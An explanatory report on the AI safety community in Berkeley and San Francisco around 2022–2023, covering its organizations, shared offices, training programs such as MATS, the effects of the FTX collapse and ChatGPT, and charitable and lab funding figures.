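# The AI Safety Community in Berkeley and San Francisco in 2023, After ChatGPT

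## Background: who worked on AI safety in Berkeley and San Francisco when ChatGPT appeared

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In Berkeley and San Francisco, the phrase usually means preventing a catastrophe from AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2022. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Small groups in both cities had worked on these problems for years before the public took much interest in late 2022 and 2023, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the model GPT-4.

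The field was tiny when ChatGPT appeared. One estimate from September 2022 put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 worldwide, plus about 100 people working on policy and other non-technical questions. The technical figure was uncertain, with a range of roughly 100 to 560, because the estimate was based on staff pages, publication lists and asking around.

### The organizations

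These were the main organizations and shared offices in the two cities in November 2022. The last column gives the number of technical safety researchers from the same estimate. In this field, a "lab" is a company that trains leading AI models.

| Name | City | What it did | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley | Theoretical research on alignment | 10 |
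| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley | University research on AI that is provably beneficial | 25 |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley | Alignment experiments on language models | 12 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Berkeley | Search for alignment methods that would still work on much stronger models | 2 |
| Lightcone Offices | Berkeley | Shared workspace for researchers and small groups | – |
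| Constellation | Berkeley | Shared workspace, mostly for staff of established organizations | – |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Lab; trained the GPT models and had a safety team | 20 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Lab; trained models and studied how to make them safe | 15 |
| Open Philanthropy | San Francisco | Largest charitable funder of AI safety; now named Coefficient Giving | – |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | San Francisco | Safety research, and courses and competitions to draw in others | 10 |

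The researchers in the table total 94, about a third of the world total. The real local share was probably higher, because the table leaves out smaller Berkeley groups and people on personal grants. Independent researchers are people who do AI safety research outside the labs, either at a nonprofit or on a personal grant.

MIRI is by far the oldest of the nonprofits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 under a different name. Its first stated mission, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it turned to the risk of an unfriendly one later. Half the organizations in the table were less than two years old when ChatGPT came out. Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI around the same time and started ARC.

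CHAI had the most conventional academic setting, as part of the university's main AI laboratory, though private donors funded it. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), by the center's director, argues that researchers should be able to prove that a system will behave well in situations nobody expected, because seeming to behave well is not enough. In a CHAI project that year, programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level lost to a strategy that no human player would fall for, which illustrates his concern.

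The two shared offices tied these groups together. Both were in downtown Berkeley, close to the university and the train station, according to a guide for visitors that two local community members, ES and Vaidehi, wrote in the summer of 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong, had opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. About 40 people worked there in a given week, and about 140 had access. Redwood Research, with a staff of about 30, ran Constellation, which also hosted people from ARC, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and a new grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund. Funders therefore worked in the same rooms as people who depended on their grants. ES and Vaidehi warned newcomers that this could create complicated social dynamics, and that applicants an office turned down might never learn why.

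### Effective altruists, rationalists and their money

Most of the people working on AI safety came from two overlapping movements. One of them, effective altruism (EA), tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) traces the movement's interest in AI to an argument from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today. If their lives count as much as present ones, then preventing human extinction does more good than almost anything else, and advanced AI might cause extinction. The argument drew students from leading universities into AI safety. It also drew some of them into building advanced AI, because many effective altruists expected the same technology to solve other large problems. Effective altruists worked at OpenAI and Anthropic as well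 as at the nonprofits, so the labs and their critics shared a social circle.

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, where many of the early arguments about AI risk appeared. The site's first material came from blog posts that Yudkowsky began writing in 2006. ES and Vaidehi thought that effective altruists and rationalists overlapped more in Berkeley than anywhere else. San Francisco's effective altruists included fewer rationalists and more professionals, and spread their attention over more causes.

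The two groups did not always get on. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote in an October 2022 note that aggressive EA recruitment had pushed much of the rationalist community out of its place in the Bay Area, and that some clear thinking about alignment had been lost as a result. He later published the note in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. This is one insider's judgment, and no survey exists to test it.

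Funding for AI safety came from very few people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, financed Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune with Skype, was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Individual researchers more often went to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the median AI safety grant at $25,000 for the LTFF and $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. The LTFF had many small donors, but it also depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided around 40% of its money in 2022.

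Much of the field's other funding already depended on cryptocurrency before FTX became a donor. Tallinn's grantmaking jumped to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, and the *Timeline of AI safety* attributes much of the increase to the price of Ethereum. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous crypto donor that year.

### Why two cities

Most effective altruists lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area, so effective altruism alone cannot explain the concentration there. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 6.2% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, slightly fewer than the 7.3% in London.

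ES and Vaidehi first attributed the clustering of safety groups in the Bay Area to "founders' effects", meaning that the important early organizations had started there and attracted others. A reader pointed out that GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, began in New York, MIRI began outside California, and LessWrong began as a collaboration between people in different places. GiveWell and MIRI had moved west to be near their donors, so the reader proposed "funders' effects" instead. The reader added that the Bay Area probably had more advanced AI research than any other metropolitan area in the world, with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley all close by, so even someone starting from scratch would have good reason to put safety groups there.

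Donors seem to explain MIRI's move, while the AI industry seems to be the better explanation for Anthropic and ARC, whose founders came straight from a San Francisco lab.

By 2022, the concentration of people working on AI safety in the area was attracting more of them. Some came for summer training programs such as SERI MATS (now MATS), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about two months. Newcomers paid $1,600 to $1,800 a month for a room within walking distance of the offices. The visitors' guide describes the community as mostly white and male, with pressure to work hard and, at times, gloom about humanity's chances. Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in that atmosphere, and that some said their thinking improved once they left Berkeley.

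### Two shocks in one month

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange worth $32 billion on paper. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he had gone into finance to give the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and talked of giving up to $1 billion a year. Its whole team resigned in an open letter on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next morning (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*).

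AI safety lost a source of funding when FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that FTX gave the field about $20 million in grants from February to June 2022, or about $32 million if the count runs to August. The larger figure leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of the donations FTX made in the three months before the bankruptcy. It may still be too high, since some of the grants may never have reached anyone. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, relays a *New York Times* count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. Of that, $500 million was an investment that bought shares in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so is close to the estimate from the grant records.

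The damage went beyond past grants, because people had made plans around money that was still to come. When the fund's advisers resigned, they said they expected most of its current grants to go unpaid. ARC had already received its $1.25 million grant, but it announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. ARC called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other willing donors. It returned the grant, minus expenses, by 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a new grant to ARC in November 2022, also for $1.25 million. The matching amounts suggest that this grant replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy described it only as two years of general support.

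ARC conceded that groups which had already spent their FTX money were in a harder position. CAIS had received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried in 2022, and GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported that the managers of the bankruptcy later looked into recovering it. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* records that Lightcone also drew on the Future Fund that year. In January 2023, Lightcone decided to close its offices. Reputations suffered too, and Kahn feared that disillusionment with effective altruism would put talented students off the field.

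ChatGPT came out on November 30, nineteen days after the bankruptcy. Russell called it a turning point that moved powerful AI from hypothetical debate into mainstream discussion, and the increase in his own media appearances supports that. A selection of them in CHAI's report includes four from August to November 2022 and thirteen from April 2023 alone. Some of the April interviews were about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the increase was not due to ChatGPT alone.

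FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared so close together that their effects in 2023 are hard to separate. FTX's collapse removed charitable money, while ChatGPT brought attention and investors, but both could have increased the number of people applying for grants. A grantmaker with more applicants in 2023 might have been seeing newcomers inspired by ChatGPT or researchers who had lost their salaries when FTX collapsed, and a count of applications doesn't distinguish between them. Some changes began before either event. Habryka had already put his doubts about the whole network in writing in October 2022.

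### Outside events of 2023

- **March 14:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **March 22:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter asking labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months.
- **May 30:** CAIS published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
- **September 25:** Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic.
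- **November 1–2:** The British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **November 17:** OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the evidence about the local community in 2023 comes from the organizations' own progress reports, attendance figures and applicant numbers. Nobody else could have collected these. But organizations decide what to count and when to publish, and those raising money have reasons to show growth.

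Grant records are harder to embellish because they list a recipient and a sum, but they rarely show where the work took place. The Future Fund's AI safety grants included $1.5 million for a researcher at Cornell, in New York State, and a total for the field counts that money alongside grants to Berkeley groups. Annual totals can also mislead. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $11 million in 2021 to cover five years, so its spending appears to jump in one year and drop in the next, even if the center's budget did not change.

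Reporters can ask questions that insiders avoid, but they look for what is striking. For example, the $530 million figure for FTX is an accurate count of money given or promised, but it gives a poor idea of what an ordinary safety nonprofit stood to lose.

First-hand accounts contain details missing from the other records, but the people who wrote them had jobs, friendships and reputations at stake. Habryka had taken Future Fund money and helped build the network he was condemning. He also wrote that some of his gloom might come from watching his social world become more professional and lose things he had liked about it.

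## Offices, training programs and new groups: what the organizations' own counts show

On January 26, 2023, Lightcone told the people using its Berkeley offices that it would close them after March 24. Its leaders had come to doubt that helping the whole community grow was good for the world. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices since August 2021, but that figure includes guests and partygoers. In an ordinary week, about 40 keycard holders came, and guests probably brought the total to between 50 and 60 people.

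The offices' monthly costs were $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink, and about $5,000 in contractors' time. Lightcone estimated that its own staff's time cost another $75,000 a year. The total was about $1.4 million a year, or $35,000 for each keycard holder who came in during an ordinary week. Lightcone said the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be because Lightcone had started in a WeWork (a building with short-term office rentals) and then spent a year deciding where to go next. A commenter reviewing Lightcone's 2022 finances used a much higher figure for the running costs, $3 million, and Lightcone did not dispute it. Lightcone had not yet published accounts for that year, so it is hard to tell what the larger figure covers.

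### How much of FAR Labs was new

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was one of three organizations that had their main office at the Lightcone Offices. In March 2023, the month those offices closed, it opened its own shared office, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley. Six months later, FAR Labs had about 30 members, and FAR AI invited outsiders to apply and set a target of 40 to 50. By December, FAR Labs had about 40 members, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023).

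The office went from nothing to 40 members in nine months, but most of this growth looks like relocation. The organizations working there in December were FAR AI itself, AI Impacts and MATS. FAR AI and AI Impacts had been two of Lightcone's three main tenants, and MATS scholars had used the Lightcone Offices for two and a half months at a time. Lightcone also had about 40 people in an ordinary week. The increase from 30 to 40 in the autumn may be real growth, though some of those ten people could have come from other offices in Berkeley.

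The bigger change was in who paid. Lightcone had paid for its offices with grants. FAR AI ran FAR Labs at cost or a slight loss, and wanted members' fees to cover the full cost eventually.

FAR AI grew from its start in July 2022 to 12 full-time staff by December 2023. It had enough money to hire one or two more technical staff over the next year but wanted to hire up to five. It also counted more than 160 machine learning researchers at its events, but about 140 of them were at a workshop in New Orleans.

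### A closed office and a $16.5 million hotel

Lightcone had already bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, and originally planned to move the offices there. Jaan Tallinn lent it about $16.5 million for the property, and Lightcone expected to eventually have to repay him or give him the hotel. The buildings, with about 20,000 square feet of floor space, had mold and water damage. By spring 2023, Lightcone had spent more on the renovation than the $3.3 million it had borrowed for construction, and it expected upkeep to cost around $500,000 a year.

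The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus with offices, housing and event space. MATS used the full campus for its winter 2023–24 program, and scholars lived and worked there, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

Tallinn's loan would have paid for almost 12 years of the old offices at $1.4 million a year. In March 2023, Lightcone was in the middle of its largest investment in a meeting place for the community, though someone who counted only open offices would have thought it was pulling out.

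### Constellation and the criticism of Redwood

Constellation stayed open throughout 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) records a $3 million grant for the office in June. People from roughly 20 organizations worked there, including some Open Philanthropy staff.

An anonymous group had criticized that arrangement three months earlier, at the end of March, in a long assessment of Redwood, which ran the office. The group counted about $21 million in funding for Redwood since 2021, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, and estimated that a third of the total had gone to Constellation. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood to use the space, and one of its chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Because of these ties, the group doubted that Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood's work impartially.

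Their other main complaint was that Redwood had grown too fast and then lost staff. It had 15 researchers at its peak and 10 when they wrote. About ten people had left, through several rounds of layoffs and other departures. The critics described work trials that lasted up to four months, a high rate of burnout, and staff who lost their jobs after a personal crisis made them temporarily less productive. They also thought Redwood had published too little for the money, writing that it had three and a half times CHAI's funding but not proportionally more output.

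That ratio seems to include money for the Constellation office as research money. Without the office, Redwood had about $7 million a year, still more than twice CHAI's $3 million. CHAI also had more research staff, so the critics could have made a similar point with a fairer number.

About ten people, half of them Constellation members, had told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others there. The critics' first wording was vague, and one reader called it meaningless because every workplace expects some deference. The critics then explained that people felt they had to behave as funders and senior leaders wanted, for example in conversations at lunch. They also withdrew a complaint about unwelcome flirting after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. These corrections suggest that the critics were careful about errors, but outsiders still can't check the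 anonymous accounts.

Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed with the critics that Redwood had grown too quickly. He called this its most important error so far and said that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about it several times. But he disagreed about which research mattered most, and rated Redwood's work on causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of how a model works internally, well above the paper the critics had singled out for praise. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years, because failures always seem predictable afterward.

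A woman at ARC Evals, the team at ARC that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that she, by contrast, felt very comfortable at Constellation. Her team had used the office when the team was starting out, and had found three employees and two people on work trials through Redwood's training programs. She acknowledged that she was socially close to people at Redwood.

The fall from 15 researchers to 10 is the best-supported part of this account, since Thomas's reply supports it. Not every safety group in Berkeley grew after ChatGPT made the subject popular. One of the best-funded nonprofits in the field was shrinking that winter, for reasons that had more to do with its own management than with ChatGPT.

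### MATS before and after ChatGPT

MATS's published figures are the best evidence of whether ChatGPT brought more people into training, because they cover several consecutive cohorts. Scholars usually study online for a few weeks before spending two months in Berkeley, and some go on to a longer extension there or in London.

| Cohort | Applications closed | Applicants | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
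| Summer 2022 | – | about 90 (estimate) | 30 or 31 |
| Winter 2022–23 | October 24, 2022 | – | 58 |
| Summer 2023 | May 7, 2023 | 461 | 60 |
| Winter 2023–24 | November 17, 2023 | 429 | 63 |

The first cohort had 31 scholars according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, or 30 according to other MATS figures. The program nearly doubled in size the following winter. ChatGPT did not cause this growth, since MATS planned to tell applicants its decisions by November 2, 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. But because those scholars arrived in Berkeley in January 2023, they could easily be mistaken for the first people ChatGPT drew in. The call for applications had suggested applying to the FTX Future Fund for money after the program, but FTX went bankrupt nine days after the decisions were due.

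After ChatGPT, the cohorts barely grew at all, from 58 to 60 and then 63.

The size of the MATS cohort depended partly on money. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that the program first chose its mentors, and each mentor set the maximum number of scholars they would take. MATS then worked out how many scholars it could afford and divided those places among the mentors, who picked from the applicants. A cohort chosen this way would have about 60 people whether 200 or 2,000 had applied, so its size is a poor measure of how many people wanted to join the field.

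The winter cohort would have shrunk if MATS had not cut the pay. Summer scholars could get a $40-an-hour stipend from a partner organization, AI Safety Support. The rate fell to $30 for the winter, and Rocket and colleagues calculated that the savings paid for about 18 extra places. At the old rate, there would have been only about 45 scholars.

MATS had reason to think it could cut pay without losing good people, because the average former scholar it surveyed would have come for $13.50 an hour and 35% would have come for free. But the survey included only people who had accepted the original offer, so it missed anyone who had turned MATS down over money. MATS knew of one person who decided not to apply because of the lower rate.

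MATS wanted to give a programming test to everyone who applied to work on experiments, but could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

Mentors' time also limited MATS, which described it as its main constraint even while asking for donations. Of the winter mentors, 95% said that an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects. But money was the tighter limit in the winter, because MATS could not admit as many scholars as the mentors wanted.

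Applicant numbers are better evidence of demand. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants in both 2023 rounds. The summer rate was for admission to the online training, and 60 of the 69 people who started it went on to the research phase. In summer 2022, MATS had accepted about a third of applicants. It had 30 or 31 scholars, which implies roughly 90 applicants, so applications had increased about fivefold by spring 2023.

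ChatGPT does not account for all of this increase. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when few people had heard of it. A figure for autumn 2022 applications would show how much of the increase came before ChatGPT, but none seems to be public. MATS also advertised more widely in 2023, including on Twitter and a popular AI safety YouTube channel. Before applications closed that spring, MATS wrote that it had yet to see a massive influx from those sources.

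Then applications fell by 7% between the spring and the autumn of 2023, while public interest in AI was still high. The lower stipend and competition from two new programs at Constellation may have contributed. The programs had the same application deadline as most MATS mentors.

Many of the summer MATS scholars were already trying to enter AI safety, so a MATS place did not always mean a new person in the field. MATS gave these scholars a mentor and a place to work. When the summer scholars were asked what they would otherwise have been doing, half chose independent research, 46% chose studying on their own and 41% chose a job at a tech company (they could give several answers). In the winter, the most common answer was alignment research without a mentor (24%).

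Still, the program was large for such a small field. Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers worldwide. The two cohorts recruited after ChatGPT had 123 scholars between them, about a quarter as many, although some were probably already among the 500. By the spring of 2023, critics were saying that training programs produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs for. MATS called this concern real and important, but answered that some former scholars' projects were attracting funding and hiring others. By the end of the program, though, scholars in the winter cohort were more likely to see funding as an obstacle to their careers than they had been at the start.

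About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS (2026) made about 120 offers. That is nearly five times as many applicants as in summer 2023, for about twice as many places.

### New programs at Constellation

The two programs that competed with MATS were the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researcher Program. AF, billz and colleagues (2023) announced them on October 26 in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*, with about 20 places in each. Astra was for people who wanted to do research under an experienced adviser. The Visiting Researcher Program invited researchers to bring their existing work to Constellation for eight weeks and meet possible collaborators. Both programs started in January 2024, so neither trained anyone in 2023.

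Together with MATS, the new programs brought the number of places in Berkeley that winter to a little over 100. The winter before had a similar number, between 88 and 108, made up of 58 MATS scholars and the 30 to 50 junior people Redwood brought in for a month of research on the inner workings of models. The main change was that people stayed longer, since the new programs lasted two or three months.

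Counting programs overstates how much the supply of mentors grew. Four researchers, including Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, mentored at both MATS and Astra. Ryan Kidd, who helped run MATS, advised applicants interested in AI governance to choose Astra because MATS had no governance mentors that winter.

Constellation later became a separate nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy gave it two more grants totaling $16.75 million. In 2026 its Berkeley center has more than 300 visitors a week. Astra now lasts five months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety, but the figure comes from a page meant to attract applicants, and some of the fellows might have found such jobs anyway.

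### Where the new groups settled

In the spring of 2023, MATS named two new organizations that its former scholars had founded, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. By November, Kidd listed five, adding Timaeus, Cadenza and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Kidd was making the case for MATS to people choosing between it and Astra, and didn't give founding dates or cities. The list is evidence that training led to new groups, but it doesn't show how many of them added to the community in Berkeley and San Francisco.

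Some new groups settled outside the Bay Area, including Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. MATS held a career fair in Berkeley in the summer of 2023, and 12 organizations and independent researchers took part. MATS had asked scholars beforehand which employers they most wanted to meet. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS left Apollo off the list because it knew of nobody from Apollo in Berkeley.

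## Funding and lab hiring: what grant, company and career records show

Grants paid for almost all the offices and training programs in Berkeley, and the biggest charitable funders gave less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Stephen McAleese calculated the totals from the funders' grant databases for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The 2022 figures come from the first version, which he published in mid-2023, and the 2023 figures come from a later update.

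| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million |
| SFF | $7 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | $5 million | $4.3 million |
| FTX Future Fund | up to $32 million | – |
| Total | up to $117 million | about $80 million |

The four funders' total AI safety giving fell by about 31% from 2022 to 2023, and FTX accounts for nearly all of the drop. The other three together gave $85 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023, though SFF quadrupled its AI safety giving and Open Philanthropy reduced its own by more than a third.

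Open Philanthropy's giving fell partly because of how grants are dated. McAleese seems to count a whole grant in the year it was awarded, even if the money has to last several years, as CHAI's five-year grant did. Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS $5.16 million in November 2022 and another $4.0 million in April 2023, so McAleese's method puts the two grants in different years. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, lists both in 2023, at $9.19 million, with Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz's charitable money, as the payer. Moving the first CAIS grant into 2023 would reduce the fall in Open Philanthropy's giving from $27 million to about $17 million, but that isn't a corrected figure, because other grants would move too, some of them in the opposite direction.

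In July 2023 McAleese forecast that the major EA funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year, including $50 million from Open Philanthropy. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) agreed that spending would probably fall but doubted that it would fall by 30%. They counted about $36 million in public grants from Open Philanthropy by the end of July and projected closer to $60 million for the year.

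The final figure of $46 million was lower than either projection. If both counts used the same definition of AI safety, Open Philanthropy awarded only about $10 million in the last five months of the year. McAleese's 30% was almost exactly right for the total, but only if the 2022 figure includes FTX.

### What reached Berkeley and San Francisco

All of these totals are worldwide. One of Open Philanthropy's largest AI safety grants of 2023, $6.9 million, went to Epoch, a research group whose staff mostly work remotely. The $4.0 million for CAIS went to San Francisco, and FAR AI in Berkeley got $460,000 in July.

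The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected to distribute $21.29 million in its funding round for the second half of 2023. About $4.0 million of this, just under a fifth, was to go to local organizations: CAIS and its advocacy arm (about $1.5 million), MATS ($885,000), FAR AI ($877,000), Lightcone ($410,000) and AI Impacts ($341,000). The local share is probably higher, because the recipient list also includes dozens of individual researchers whose locations it does not give.

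Tax filings are more exact than grant databases but can be just as misleading. Redwood had lost a third of its researchers by March 2023, yet ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows its expenses falling only from $12.8 million in 2022 to $12.6 million in 2023. The 2023 total includes money Redwood gave away, because gifts count as expenses. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* puts those gifts at $5.1 million. Without them, Redwood spent $7.5 million, about 40% less than the year before.

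Redwood's salary costs fell by about a third, from $5.1 million to $3.3 million. This was probably partly because Constellation's staff moved to a separate payroll, since a related organization paid three of Redwood's managers a further $245,000 in 2023. But the research team was shrinking too, with at least four technical staff leaving Redwood between June and November. The largest gift, $4.9 million, may also have been part of Constellation's separation from Redwood. In 2024 Redwood took in just $22,000 and covered its costs from its reserves.

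Kindora, a website that summarizes tax filings, lists FAR AI's 2023 revenue as $8.1 million and its expenses as $2.8 million. There is no earlier full year to compare this with because FAR AI incorporated in October 2022 and another nonprofit handled its finances before then, as FAR AI explains in *We are committed to transparency*.

FAR AI's revenue exceeded its spending, which is odd for a group that was asking for money. This may be because charities often have to record a multi-year grant as revenue all at once. Some of the money may also have arrived late in the year, or with conditions on how FAR AI could spend it.

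### The shortage for individuals

In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a grant from the LTFF, wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than good projects. He reported that this had reversed "within the past month or two". His evidence was mostly word of mouth. Commenters agreed, and some wrote that FAR AI and CAIS wanted more money, though CAIS had received $4.0 million three months earlier. Almost any nonprofit could use more money, so these comments are weaker evidence than the funders' own numbers.

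Another commenter thought the shortage had begun with the FTX collapse, because FTX's money and promises had drawn many people into the field in 2022 and they were now all applying to the remaining funders. That would explain a surge of applications in mid-2023 even if ChatGPT had played no part, although Wentworth also mentioned that alignment had gone mainstream.

One of Wentworth's examples was Lightspeed Grants, a new program open to individuals as well as nonprofits. Lightcone ran it, and Tallinn was the main funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. About 600 applicants asked for around $150 million, and Lightspeed had planned to give out $5 million, about 3% of the amount requested.

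Lightspeed did not have enough money for every project worth funding, but the shortfall was much smaller than the gap between its budget and the total requested. Applicants could ask for any amount, and many applied to several funders for the same project. One evaluator thought that $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard of earlier grant rounds, and that evaluators might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed ended up recommending $9.62 million in grants, which was nearly twice its original budget and roughly half to two-thirds of that evaluator's first estimate.

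The LTFF mattered more to individuals. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) asked the public in August for about $2.7 million over six months. They wanted the fund to give out $1 million a month. They blamed low donations mainly on the FTX collapse, and partly on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Habryka, who also helped run the LTFF, said many of the unfunded applications came from MATS scholars who wanted to continue research they had started in the program. He rated these applications above the usual standard.

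By September 13 the LTFF's appeal had raised about $1.1 million, and Open Philanthropy's matching brought the total to $3.3 million. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months but could still make good use of more.

The LTFF's later reports suggest that getting a grant stayed difficult:

| Period | Paid out | Grants | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
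| January 2022 – April 2023 (16 months) | $12.16 million | 327 | 37.4% |
| May 2023 – March 2024 (11 months) | $5.36 million | 141 | 19.3% |

The first row comes from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and the second from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The LTFF's spending fell from about $760,000 a month to about $490,000, half of what it had wanted to spend. It received 825 applications in the second period, or 75 a month, compared with an estimated 55 to 60 a month earlier, based on the acceptance rate at the time. An applicant's chances halved because the LTFF made fewer grants and received more applications. Not all of these applicants worked on AI, which received about two-thirds of the LTFF's money in 2023.

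### Why Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap

Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who ran its technical AI safety grants, wrote in September that the problem was a shortage of staff on all of its teams working on AI. Skoglund and Jona noted that she was the only grantmaker who focused mainly on technical safety. Cotra had started making grants in November 2022 and spent her first months on researchers who had lost FTX funding. She chose not to hold an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. Favaloro, a colleague who later set up a second team for these grants, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending.

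Both sides can be right, because they were talking about different funders. Open Philanthropy had money but too few people to spend it. The LTFF and Lightspeed ran out of money after their reviewers had already picked out good applications.

A commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with one overworked grantmaker will prefer large grants. It could then be easier for a known organization to get $1 million than for a stranger to get $10,000.

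Open Philanthropy stopped its guaranteed grants to the LTFF that summer, even though the obvious fix was to give the fund more money and let it choose the grants. It offered $2 for every $1 from other donors instead, up to $3.5 million. Both organizations wanted more distance from each other. The LTFF wanted to be able to disagree with its biggest donor, and Open Philanthropy was partly worried about its reputation. Those aims were reasonable, but the change left individual researchers waiting on a public fundraiser while the largest funder in the field had money it couldn't assess applications for.

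One piece of evidence against Cotra's account, which another commenter pointed out, is that Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants after FTX collapsed, on the grounds that less money was available in total. A funder short only of staff would not need to do that. Still, Open Philanthropy increased its overall budget and wanted to spend more on AI safety but spent less, which looks more like a shortage of staff than of money.

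### Money for the labs

Anthropic had no trouble raising money. Google invested about $300 million around the start of 2023, and a round in May raised $450 million. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, with $1.25 billion paid up front. In October, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million paid up front. McAleese put Anthropic's total funding at $1.5 billion in mid-2023, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later updated that figure to over $7 billion.

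The $7 billion in lab investment and the $80 million from charities don't show that safety money had moved into the labs, because they are different kinds of funding. An investor gets shares and expects a return, and a lab spends most of the money on chips, products and staff who don't work on safety. Some of it also goes back to the investor, as Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main cloud provider.

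A fairer comparison would use the labs' spending on safety research, but they did not publish it. McAleese tried to estimate it by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb, and actual ratios varied: total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood. He estimated $2.9 million to $20 million a year for OpenAI and $6.2 million to $32 million for Anthropic. Even the top of Anthropic's range is less than 1% of Amazon's $4 billion.

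These estimates rely on guesses that the teams had 5 to 20 people at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. McAleese acknowledged that the estimates are probably too low because labs spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's main promise to the team was 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over those four years. If OpenAI had secured only $500 million worth, the team's share would have been $100 million, more than Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF gave to AI safety in 2023.

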